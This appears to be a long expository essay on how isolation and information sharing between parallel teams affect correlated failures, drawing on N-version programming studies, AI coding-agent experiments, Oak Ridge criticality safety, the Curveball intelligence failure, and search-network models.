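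Suppose that two teams never communicate and that 10% of cases are hard. Each team fails with probability 0.55 on a hard case and 0.05 on any other. Each team then fails 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 10% of the time. Both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%, instead of the 1% that independence would give. Once one team has failed on a case, the chance that the case is hard rises from 10% to 55%, and the other team's chance of failing rises from 10% to 32.5%. This is a correlation of 0.25 in the earlier formula.

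Difficulty also limits how much an organization gains by adding teams. The table extends the example to more teams. "All fail" is the organization's risk of failure if the selector can always recognize a sound result. "Majority fails" is the risk if the teams' results go to a vote.

| Teams | All fail | All fail, if independent | Majority fails | Majority fails, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
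| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.1% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.001% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 0.15% | 0.00001% | 6.1% | 0.3% |

Adding teams beyond the third barely improves a vote, and adding the seventh makes it slightly worse. Most teams are wrong on the hard cases, so a larger vote is more likely to pick the wrong answer on them. With a very large number of teams, the vote would fail on nearly all the hard cases and almost none of the others, which brings the risk back to 10%. A selector who can recognize a sound result keeps benefiting from more teams. So the last step of the argument for firewalls, that another team's result will survive, is not enough, because the selector also has to find that result, even if most teams disagree with it.

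The model treats hiring a programmer as a random draw from a population, but nobody can list that population or measure the difficulty of each input in a new project. Littlewood and colleagues add that difficulty depends on how people develop the program as well as on the problem. An input may be hard because the mathematics is hard, or because every programmer in the population learned the same misleading method. Because the model combines these causes, a manager can use it to predict that separated teams' failures will be correlated, but not how strongly.

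Measuring the joint failure rate directly becomes impractical as the required rate falls. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 4,600 consecutive uses without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses. For once in a million, the tester would need about 4.6 million. Testing two programs to one in a thousand each and multiplying the rates doesn't avoid this work, because multiplying assumes that the programs fail independently, which is in doubt. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify this assumption for software that must almost never fail.

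### Choosing methods that differ

If difficulty depends on the method, a manager can try to give the teams methods that have trouble with different cases. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model by giving each input one difficulty for method A and another for method B. The chance that both teams fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties, which measures how far the difficulties rise and fall together. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the teams then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

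In the earlier example, suppose each team still fails 10% of the time overall, but the 10% of cases that are hard for A are easy for B, and the reverse. On each set of hard cases, both teams fail with probability 0.55 × 0.05. On the remaining 80% of cases, both fail with probability 0.05². In total, both fail 0.75% of the time, compared with 1% for independent teams and 3.25% for teams that worked apart but found the same cases hard. The benefit shrinks if the sets overlap. When a tenth of A's hard cases are also hard for B, the joint failure rate rises to 1%.

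Airbus used deliberate differences of this kind in the flight-control software of its A320. A manager might require different programming languages, algorithms or test procedures, or tell one team to avoid the approach that everybody would try first. However, some differences have no effect on failures. Two teams that write in different languages will still both forget the 180-degree case if nobody taught them to check it. Requiring an unfamiliar method may also make a team fail more often overall, which can outweigh the benefit of the lower correlation.

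Littlewood and Miller's result shows that, in theory, teams can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. It does not guarantee that a manager can choose suitable methods in advance, because the manager would have to know which cases will be hard for each method.

### Programs written by AI

Developing many versions of a program used to be expensive. AI models can now write them in large numbers, so researchers can repeat the old experiments and vary the "programmer" on purpose.

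Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them write, run and correct code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which produced one program. They then took the 48 programs that passed the same kind of 200-test entry check and ran them on a million random inputs.

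Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 such inputs expected if failures were independent. The other 21 programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these pairs combined different agents or different languages. Most of the failures came from two of the fifteen conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs checked the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them. The researchers attribute some of the other failures to an ambiguous passage in the specification, but this one is a geometry mistake of the kind the students had made forty years earlier.

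The results support voting less strongly than Ron and colleagues believe. The average single program failed 387 times in a million, and the average group of three failed 131 times. But one very bad program produced more than half of all the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, but 10,296 of those had at least two perfect members, which guaranteed a correct majority. Of the other 7,000 groups, only 1,548 never failed.

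Voting therefore protected well against accidentally choosing a very bad program. The worst program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting protected much less against the common mistake about circles. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs. Voting had helped the students' programs more, reducing failures from about 700 to about 40. Someone who knew which agent to trust could also have done better than any vote, because none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

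A single specification could be unusual. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve language models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. For each pair of imperfect programs that remained, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if each program's failures were spread randomly across the tests.

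On ordinary tests, the overlap averaged about two standard deviations above chance, and about two thirds of the pairs overlapped significantly more than chance. On tests at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted input, it averaged 3.4 standard deviations above chance. The comparison treats all tests within each group as equally hard, so some of the overlap must be the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, though joint failures do the same damage whatever their cause.

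Voting raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. To see how much correlation had cost, the researchers worked out what fraction of the gain available under independence the groups of three had achieved:

| Members of the group | Same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
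| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most. Changing the prompt made little difference, even though one style included explicit instructions to find unconventional solutions. This fits Littlewood and Miller's theory, under which a change of method helps only if it changes which cases are hard. The two models whose failures overlapped least achieved 59% of the possible gain, so choosing a partner carefully helps more than mixing at random.

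But the most reliable pair of models reached 0.97, while the better model in that pair reached 0.98 alone. Voting helps more when nobody knows which program is best, as is often the case before a system goes into use.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On a problem about how values on a grid are connected, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them used the same kind of shortcut, relying on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignoring where the values lay. A selector who saw only the test results would have overestimated how differently the programs worked.

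We can't tell from either study exactly how newer AI systems will behave. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, partly because of their cost, and found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. The programs were also small, and the problems had clear right answers. The researchers argue that failures are more likely to be independent on these contest problems than in real projects, which add vague requirements that every team may misread. That is plausible, though a larger project also offers more ways to do the work differently.

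### What a firewall can and cannot separate

These experiments show that isolation does not make failures independent, but they cannot show how much it reduces the correlation, because none had a comparison group of programmers who were free to talk. Students who shared code might well have copied each other's faults and produced many more joint failures. A firewall stops teams from passing errors directly to each other, but their failures can still be correlated because of hard cases, the common specification, and whatever the teams learned from the same teachers or, for AI systems, from the same data or base model.

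Information can also pass between teams through the project's managers. Littlewood and colleagues note that if one team finds a fault in the specification, the managers may send a correction to every team. Knight and Leveson did this when a student's question revealed a general flaw. A sensible manager would share a correction because it can remove an error from every version, but a mistaken correction introduces the same error into all of them.

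A firewall can even make errors from the specification more likely. Boeing decided against having separate teams write different versions of the software for its 777 airliner. According to Littlewood and colleagues, this was because the arrangement would have restricted communication between the software engineers and the system engineers, who work on the aircraft's systems as a whole. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements, which would affect every version. Boeing did use different kinds of processor in the aircraft's computers, as Airbus did.

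The correlation formula shows how this trade can make the project less safe. Suppose two teams each fail 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.3, so that both fail 3.7% of the time. A strict firewall lowers the correlation to 0.25, but each team then fails 12% of the time because the teams can no longer ask enough questions. Both now fail 4.1% of the time, even though their failures are less correlated.

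The leaders of the imagined AI project could make the two teams less likely to fail together, without this drawback, by giving them different training methods or different rewards and letting each team question the instructions freely.

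## How shared findings spread fixes and errors

Letting two teams share findings can spread errors as well as corrections, but keeping them apart does not make their failures independent. Whether sharing helps the organization depends on how often errors and corrections each spread, and on what the organization does with the two teams' results.

### A model of two teams

A small model shows why. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

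Two teams each build a system, and each system has a serious flaw with probability 0.2, independently of the other. Nobody knows yet which systems are flawed. The teams then compare their work. If only one system is flawed, its team corrects the flaw with probability *f* (for "fix"). With probability *e* (for "error"), the other team copies the flaw instead, perhaps because the flawed method gets better test scores. Otherwise both systems stay as they were. If both systems are sound, or both are flawed, the comparison changes nothing.

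Take 1,000 such projects, with *f* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.1. In 320 of them exactly one system is flawed. Sharing repairs 160 of these, spoils 32 and leaves 128 unchanged:

| | Both sound | One flawed | Both flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 640 | 320 | 40 |
| Sharing | 800 | 128 | 72 |

Sharing reduces the number of flawed systems from 400 to 272 but raises the number of projects with no sound system from 40 to 72.

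Suppose the selector can recognize a sound system and releases it. The project then fails only if both systems are flawed, which has probability 0.04 + 0.32*e*. Fixes do not appear in this formula because, when only one system is flawed, the selector would have picked the other anyway. Copying a flaw makes both systems flawed, so sharing can only raise the risk of failure.

A selector who cannot tell the systems apart might as well toss a coin. The released system is then flawed whenever both are, and half the time when one is:

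0.04 + 0.32*e* + ½ × 0.32(1 − *e* − *f*) = 0.2 + 0.16(*e* − *f*)

Sharing now helps if fixes are more common than copied errors.

Finally, suppose the organization uses both systems and a flaw in either would be disastrous. The risk of disaster is then 0.36 − 0.32*f*. Copying an error from one system to the other doesn't add to the risk, because one flawed system is already enough to cause disaster, so sharing can only help.

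| Use of the systems | Risk | No sharing | *f* = 0.5, *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release one, and recognize a sound system | 0.04 + 0.32*e* | 4% | 7.2% |
| Release one, chosen blindly | 0.2 + 0.16(*e* − *f*) | 20% | 13.6% |
| Release both, and either flaw is disastrous | 0.36 − 0.32*f* | 36% | 20% |

The same conversation between the same teams nearly doubles the risk for one organization and almost halves it for another.

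Most real selectors fall between perfect and blind. Let *s* be the chance that the selector picks the sound system when exactly one is flawed. Sharing then lowers the risk if *f*(1 − *s*) is greater than *e* × *s*. The left side covers repairs in cases the selector would have got wrong, and the right side covers copied flaws in cases it would have got right. With *f* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.1, sharing is better if *s* is below five sixths, and a firewall is better if the selector is more reliable than that.

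This matters for the imagined AI project, where the flaw does not lower a model's test scores and may even raise them. A committee that relies on those scores could do worse than a coin toss. If it picked the sound model only one time in five, sharing would cut the risk of releasing a flawed model from 29.6% to 17.4%. The better the organization's tests are, the more sense a firewall makes. If staff keep using the losing model internally, for example to write code, the leaders should worry about a flaw in either model.

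### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is the case where both teams' systems are flawed and comparing notes exposes a flaw. Each team may spot the other's mistake, or notice its own when it has to explain its work to an outsider. Let *g* be the chance that sharing repairs at least one of two flawed systems. Even a perfect selector then gains from sharing if 0.04*g* is greater than 0.32*e*, so *g* must be more than eight times *e*. If *e* is 0.1, *g* must exceed 0.8.

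That requirement is demanding only because teams whose failures are independent seldom both build flawed systems. In the programming experiments, separate teams' failures were correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, both systems are flawed 8.8% of the time and exactly one is flawed 22.4% of the time, so *g* has to be only about two and a half times *e*. Correlation therefore weakens the case for paying for a second team, but if the organization already has two, it is a reason to let them share findings.

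Sharing can also spoil two sound systems, for example if both teams adopt a tool with a hidden fault. Since 64% of the projects start with two sound systems, even a small chance of this matters. If it happened in 2% of those projects, every risk in the table above would rise by about 1.3 percentage points, including the risk for an organization that releases both systems.

The model also covers only one exchange about one flaw. Teams that talk for months may converge, which would make their later mistakes more alike and leave the selector fewer differences to learn from, and both effects favour a firewall.

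### Warnings and finished products

No one seems to have measured *f* or *e* for real teams, but we can say what should raise one and lower the other.

A shared finding is less likely to spread an error if the receiving team can check it. When one AI team reports that its reward code could read the model's reasoning, the other team can check its own code for the same problem. If the report is wrong or doesn't apply, the second team will find out. A claim that a certain mix of training data makes models more honest is much harder to check. The second team may have no good test for honesty and would have to take the claim on trust.

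The effect of sharing a finding also depends on its form. With a warning, the receiving team learns where to look. If the warning is mistaken, the team usually loses some time and leaves its system unchanged, though it might "repair" something that was sound. A team that adopts a finished product, such as a piece of code, a dataset or an intelligence assessment, also takes on any faults the makers missed. But the product may fix more than a warning would, because the team does not have to work out the repair itself.

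In another invented example, a warning has *f* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.02, while a finished repair has *f* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.3. If the selector can recognize a sound system, the risk is 4.6% with the warning and 13.6% with the finished repair. If the choice is blind, the risks are 12.3% and 15.2%. The finished repair does better only when both systems go into use, with a risk of 16.8% against 20% for the warning.

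Errors also spread less if the origin of a finding stays visible. A reader who knows where two reports came from can tell whether they are independent. If someone withdraws a finding, the people who relied on it can work out what else they need to correct.

In *Los Alamos From Below*, his memoir of the wartime laboratory, Feynman describes how errors spread through a calculation on punched-card machines. A deck of about fifty cards went through the machines in repeated cycles, and in each cycle a wrong number spoiled a few more of the neighbouring cards. A mistake at card 39 would first affect cards 37 to 39, then cards 36 to 40 in the next cycle. The staff had no time to start again, so they ran about ten cards around the mistake as a separate deck. The smaller deck went through the machines faster, which let them catch up with the full deck and replace the bad cards. This worked because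 they knew where the error had started and how fast it spread. An organization that keeps no record of who used which finding can't isolate and correct the affected work in this way.

### The uranium at Oak Ridge

The physicist Richard Feynman also took part in a clear case of a warning crossing a firewall. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge did different parts of one job under the Manhattan Project's compartmentalization, so they were not parallel teams. But Oak Ridge resembled an organization with both systems in use, because an accident in any of its buildings could have killed people.

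When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split and release more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. In a small amount of uranium, so many neutrons escape that the reaction dies out. Above a certain mass, the reaction keeps itself going and gives off deadly radiation, which engineers call a criticality accident. Water makes the dangerous mass much smaller because it slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily.

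According to Feynman, the Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and reasoned that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much purified material at once. The Army did not know that water reduced the dangerous amount, by his account to less than a tenth, perhaps a hundredth. Many workers knew far less. William Wilcox, a chemist who worked at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)* that staff could refer to uranium only by a code name, under threat of imprisonment.

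Los Alamos discovered the danger by chance. The staff at Oak Ridge had trouble measuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained, and written instructions from Los Alamos did not help. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going to see what they were doing. The Army objected that its policy was to keep all Los Alamos information in one place, but he went. When he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution through the plant, he asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

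Oppenheimer had one group calculate safe amounts for solutions and another for dry powder, and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall, and neutrons could pass between the two stacks. Staff only had to space the boxes out and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions.

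The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to pass on these rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew how the danger worked. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and gave permission. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations and started to redesign their plants.

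A few months later, Feynman returned to review the new design, which was supposed to stay safe if any single valve got stuck. He could not read the blueprints, so he pointed at a symbol that he thought might be a valve and asked what would happen if it stuck. Two engineers traced the pipes back and forth, found a weakness, and told him he was right. Feynman didn't know the answer and gave them no solution to copy, but his earlier explanation had helped them understand the hazard well enough to check.

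Hugh Paxton, who wrote safety guidance at Los Alamos, later reached a similar view. In a 1972 Los Alamos report, he warned that detailed rules from a remote office discourage staff from staying alert, because they come to assume that somebody else is looking after them. Schlesser (1992) reprinted part of the report in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, a training manual. In the same manual, Roy Reider, a safety specialist, recommended recording near misses as well as accidents, since near misses can alert people before anyone gets hurt. Segrè's conversation about the tank was this kind of warning, and it happened only because he had gone to look.

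Feynman told this story years later, to amuse and with himself as the hero, so some details may be embellished. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, from the local tourism site Explore Oak Ridge, dates the trip to 1944 and identifies the plant as Y-12.

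The danger came from missing data as well as secrecy. Paxton wrote that engineers had to design the wartime plants without guidance on criticality, because the necessary experiments could not begin until enough enriched uranium and plutonium existed. With free discussion, the Oak Ridge staff would still have lacked exact limits in 1944, but they could have learned about the effect of water, which physicists at Los Alamos already understood. Oak Ridge got its own research group on safe limits in late 1945, according to Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*.

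Criticality accidents continued even after people understood the hazard. Y-12 (2014) describes one at the plant on June 16, 1958, which exposed eight people to radiation. They spent 44 days in hospital, and all survived and went back to work. Within a year, Los Alamos and Idaho also had criticality accidents. So even a good explanation, given to people who can check it, has an *f* below 1.

Paxton's history also describes a finished rule that spread an error without doing harm. Los Alamos used tests from 1947 to derive a general rule for storing large numbers of bomb parts together. The rule was faulty, but because it was too cautious, people who relied on it kept the parts further apart than necessary. If an organization has to share a rule before anyone can verify it, a generous safety margin can make up for some of the missing checks.

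### The informant called Curveball

At Oak Ridge, the firewall held back a warning. American intelligence agencies had the opposite problem before the 2003 Iraq war. A false finding passed easily between them, but the warnings about it did not.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. They stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, whereas in earlier estimates they had said only that it could have them. After the invasion, investigators found no stocks of such weapons and no sign of the mobile factories that were supposed to make them. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report to the US president, traced the mistake largely to one man, codenamed Curveball.

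Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum abroad, told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile units. The service was Germany's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. It refused to let the Americans question him and instead sent summaries of its interviews to Defense HUMINT, the US Defense Department's service for collecting information from human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT passed almost 100 reports from him to the other agencies.

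Nobody along this route established whether he was telling the truth. Defense HUMINT saw itself as a "conduit" and left the checking to the analysts who read the reports. The analysts could tell that the story was consistent and technically plausible, but not whether he had seen what he described. FAS's *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* highlights one supposed confirmation, in which American contractors replicated the design and found that it worked. Their test showed that such a factory could exist, but it was no evidence that Iraq had built one.

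Three other informants also seemed to support his story. Each had supplied a single report about mobile facilities, and the WMD Commission found problems with all three. One, who had links to an Iraqi exile group, was a known fabricator by May 2002, and another took back his statement in October 2003. The Estimate nevertheless attributed the claim to several sources, without making clear that nearly all the reporting came from one. The commission saw a similar effect in the president's daily intelligence briefings, where a steady run of items on one topic looked like confirmation even if they all came from the same person.

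Treating repeated reports from one source as independent evidence is a serious error. If one report doubles the odds that a claim is true, a second, independent report doubles them again. But if the main doubt is whether the source is lying, a hundred reports from him are worth little more than one. Readers can correct for this only if the reports show where they came from.

Withdrawing a bad report was also difficult. When Defense HUMINT learned that the informant linked to the exile group was a fabricator, it issued a notice saying so but did not recall his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognize that the report was his, which was not always obvious from the text. In July 2002 they began using the report again. It contributed to the Estimate in October and to Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech presenting the case against Iraq to the United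 Nations in February 2003. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended the meetings that prepared the speech but did not realize that the material came from this informant.

Several people had doubts about Curveball himself:

- An American official who met him in May 2000 told colleagues at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) informally that he had turned up with a hangover, and spoke excellent English although his handlers had said he spoke none.
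- In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. It added that it was inclined to believe much of what he reported.
- In the autumn of 2002 a representative of the service that was handling him told a CIA division chief that he might be a fabricator.

The division chief passed the warning on, but at first he thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed that the agencies had plenty of other evidence. The warning looked unimportant because the origin of the finding was hidden. In December one of his subordinates argued at a meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. An analyst defended Curveball and prevailed, and the summary of the meeting played down the objections. The commission concluded that the criticism became less pointed when officials wrote it down and as it moved up through the CIA. It found no evidence that the doubts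 reached Powell. Senior officials disputed how much they had been told.

Curveball's claims therefore reached every agency as finished reports, while the doubts about him spread through conversations and e-mails, mostly inside the CIA. In the model's terms, *e* was high and *f* was low. The policymakers who used the Estimate could not judge the informants themselves, so they were like a selector who cannot tell a sound result from a flawed one. For such a selector, sharing does harm when errors spread more easily than fixes.

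A strict firewall between the agencies might have kept some of them from relying on Curveball, but it would also have blocked the doubts. Nor would it have changed the agencies' strong belief that Iraq was hiding weapons, which the commission considered the main cause. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile units took. Analysts discounted this, suggesting that Iraq might have put up a temporary structure to deceive them. Agencies with the same belief could have misread the images even if they had worked separately.

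The error may have spread beyond biological weapons. The Los Angeles Times quotes an analyst who said that much of the confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons rested on confidence about its biological ones. The commission gave more weight to a separate mistake, the misreading of satellite images of trucks at ammunition depots, so Curveball can explain only part of the misjudgment about chemical weapons.

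Checking exposed another false claim from the same period. Foreign reports said that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger, and in early October 2002 American agencies obtained the documents behind them. The CIA did not examine the documents for months, although some officials already doubted them. When the United Nations' nuclear inspectors received copies, they concluded at once that the documents were forgeries. Names and titles were wrong, and one document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The inspectors could find these errors because they had copies of the documents rather than a summary. But the CIA had the same documents, so a receiver needs both the means to check a finding and someone assigned to do it.

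Defense HUMINT later began to reissue reports from fabricators with a notice attached. When the commission reported in 2005, the agencies still had no system for tracing which finished papers relied on which source, so an error could remain in a summary after its source had been withdrawn. Rival AI teams would have the same problem if one withdrew a faulty dataset that the other had already trained on, especially because some traits can pass from one model to another through training data.

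## What communication does to a search by several groups

The agencies that relied on Curveball had shared a false report. Sharing can also do harm when every report is honest and everybody reasons correctly, because people who know the same things tend to make the same choice. This matters most when several teams are looking for a solution nobody has found yet and the organization needs only one of them to succeed.

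### Sixteen boxes

*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out exactly. The paper is a preprint by an investor, but anyone can check the arithmetic. One of sixteen boxes contains a prize. Eight searchers each receive a private clue that names one box. Each clue is right with probability 0.2 and otherwise names one of the fifteen wrong boxes at random. Each searcher may open one box, and the group succeeds if anybody finds the prize.

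If the searchers follow their own clues, the group fails only when all eight clues are wrong. The probability of that is 0.8^8, or 16.8%, so the group succeeds 83.2% of the time. If they instead share their clues and all open the box named by the most clues, that box is right 38.3% of the time, nearly twice as often as a single clue. Each searcher has made a better choice, but together they have opened only one box, so the group's chance is also 38.3%. They would have done better to ignore the clues and open eight different boxes.

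A coordinator who collects the same clues and sends the searchers to the eight most promising boxes finds the prize 85.9% of the time, so pooling the clues did not cause this loss.

| What the searchers do | Different boxes opened, on average | Chance that a given searcher has the prize box | Chance that the group finds the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the clues, all open the best guess | 1 | 38.3% | 38.3% |
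| Ignore the clues, open eight different boxes | 8 | 6.3% | 50.0% |
| Pool the clues, choose freely, split the prize | 2.7 | 34.4% | 59.9% |
| Follow their own clues | 6.2 | 20.0% | 83.2% |
| Pool the clues, open the eight best boxes | 8 | 10.7% | 85.9% |

An organization can therefore let its teams share all their findings and still require them to try different approaches.

Someone has to make the searchers spread out, though. In the third row, the searchers see all the clues, choose for themselves, and split the prize if several of them find it. Some avoid the favourite box because they might have to split the prize, but the searchers still crowd into a few boxes. Nakajima considers paying only a searcher who finds the prize alone. Anyone sharing a box would then do better to move to an empty one, so if each searcher settles on a definite box, they will fill the eight best. They would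 still need a way to decide who searches which box.

The group also does worse when only some searchers follow its guess. Its chance of success falls from 83.2% to 79.1% when one searcher does so, and to 64.3% when four do. At least one clue already points to the favourite box, so a searcher who switches to it adds nothing and may leave another box unopened.

The coordinator's advantage over searchers who work separately is only 2.7 percentage points. Eight clues name about six different boxes on average, so the coordinator can send about two searchers to boxes that no clue named. These extra searchers help only when every clue is wrong, and then they find the prize about one time in six.

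The coordinator's advantage grows if the clues are less independent than they look. Nakajima also lets each searcher, with some probability, repeat a common clue instead of receiving a fresh one. When that probability is 0.5, the correlation between two searchers' success is 0.25, the same as in the earlier example of teams that find the same cases hard. Searchers who follow their own clues then succeed 65.5% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the coordinator. When the probability is 0.9, the success rates are 31.9% and 62.1%. An organization therefore gains more from assigning different approaches to teams that learned from the same teachers or started from the same data.

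These results depend on the clues being weak. If each clue were right 60% of the time, convergence would do little harm, because searchers who all opened the pooled best guess would succeed about 97% of the time, compared with 99.9% for those who followed their own clues.

### Seeing the choice but not the reason

Teams often learn what a rival is doing before they learn why. For example, one team may hear that the other has switched to a new method but not see the results that led to the switch. This creates a risk of what economists call an information cascade, in which people rationally follow earlier choices and ignore their own information.

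*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025), a survey of research on how contact affects what groups believe, explains this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose you are fourth and draw two blue marbles and one red, after the three people before you have all announced red. The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, so your two draws together contain at least three red out of six. The second announcement adds a little more evidence for red, so you announce red too.

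The third announcement gave you almost no information, because that person would probably have said red whatever they drew. Your own announcement gives just as little to the people after you. A long line of people can therefore agree on the wrong colour, even though they would have found the right one by showing each other their marbles and counting them.

Laboratory experiments largely confirm that groups waste information in this way, though some subjects trusted their own draw over the announcements, which helped the people who came after them. This waste is a reason for an organization with several teams to be wary of a firewall that hides results but lets news of decisions through, because the teams would converge without the benefit of each other's evidence.

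### Copying on a rugged landscape

Opening one box reveals nothing about how to improve the contents of the next. Engineers and scientists, however, usually improve a solution in small steps, and they can copy a better one from someone else.

Suppose two teams are each developing an engine. They change one part at a time and keep any change that raises the engine's score. Team A's engine scores 60, and no single change improves it. Team B's engine scores only 50, but a series of small improvements would take it to 90. If B sees A's score and copies A's engine, both teams will be stuck at 60, whereas B would reach 90 if it never learned A's score. Researchers picture such a problem as a landscape in which height represents quality. Team A is at the top of a low hill, and B is partway up a higher one.

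*The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulated this kind of search with 100 agents. Each agent held a solution made up of yes-or-no choices. It could copy a better solution from an agent it was connected to, or change one of its own choices at random. When the agents were closely connected, good solutions spread fast and the average score rose quickly, but the agents soon held much the same solution and had little left to learn from each other. Agents with slower connections did worse at first but better in the long run, because more of them had time to improve their own solutions before another agent's reached them.

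*Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2010) used a related simulation to study an organization divided into subgroups. People learned mainly from others in their subgroup, so the subgroups' ideas stayed different. Links between subgroups let good ideas spread and combine with local ones, and a moderate number of links gave the best long-run results. Too many links made the organization behave like one large group, while too few kept discoveries from spreading beyond the subgroup that made them.

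The harm also depends on how people copy. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, agents who switched to a randomly chosen solution that was better than their own could outperform agents who always switched to the best one available. The agents who chose randomly still improved, but they did not all adopt the same solution.

These results do not hold for every problem. In *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving*, Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf (2014) reran Lazer and Friedman's simulation at twenty levels of difficulty, set by how many other choices affected the value of each choice. At the easiest level, an agent could improve each of its twenty choices separately. At the hardest, changing one choice altered the value of all the others. They compared agents in a line, who could copy only from their immediate neighbours, with agents who could all see each other.

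The line was more likely to find the best solution at moderate difficulty, but the difference shrank towards zero as problems became very easy or very hard. Any agent can find the best solution to an easy problem, while on a very hard one, knowing a good solution gives almost no help in finding a better one, so it matters little whether others copy it. Herrmann and colleagues found the same pattern when the agents had to plan the shortest route through up to twenty cities.

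Herrmann and colleagues also changed the measure of success from the average score of all the agents, which Lazer and Friedman had used, to how often at least one agent found the best solution. The new measure suits parallel teams, because an organization that will use only one team's result should care more about the best result than about the average.

### Giving up a good theory too early

Communication can also do harm when there are only two options and nobody copies anyone else's solution. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that scientists who share accurate results can permanently abandon the better of two theories.

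He imagines four medical researchers, A to D, who can use a familiar treatment or a new one that is actually better. Each starts with a different estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better, and uses whichever treatment looks better. C and D therefore try the new treatment, and A and B use the old one. Both trials of the new treatment happen to go slightly against it. Such a result has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each trial multiplies the odds that it is better by two thirds.

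| Researcher | Belief in the new treatment at the start | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If the researchers share their results, all four now favour the old treatment. They already know its success rate, and using it teaches them nothing about the new one, so they will never get evidence that could change their minds. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had not heard about C's trial, she would have tried the new treatment again, and her next result might have corrected the mistake.

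None of them reasoned incorrectly. D was right to lower her estimate when she heard about C's trial. But she chose the treatment that looked better to her without considering that her next trial would have benefited the other three as well.

Zollman then ran simulations with more researchers and repeated trials, using a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. He compared researchers arranged in a ring, who each saw two neighbours' results, with researchers who saw everybody's. The ring was more likely to settle on the better treatment but took much longer. He also tested every possible pattern of contact among up to six researchers. Groups of six with more connections were less reliable but generally faster.

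Two differences explain this. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in a fully connected group of six as in the most reliable group of six. When only one person still used the new treatment, that person was almost three times as likely to stop using it in the next round if the group was fully connected. With fewer connections, a run of bad luck affected only part of the group, and someone elsewhere kept testing the new treatment.

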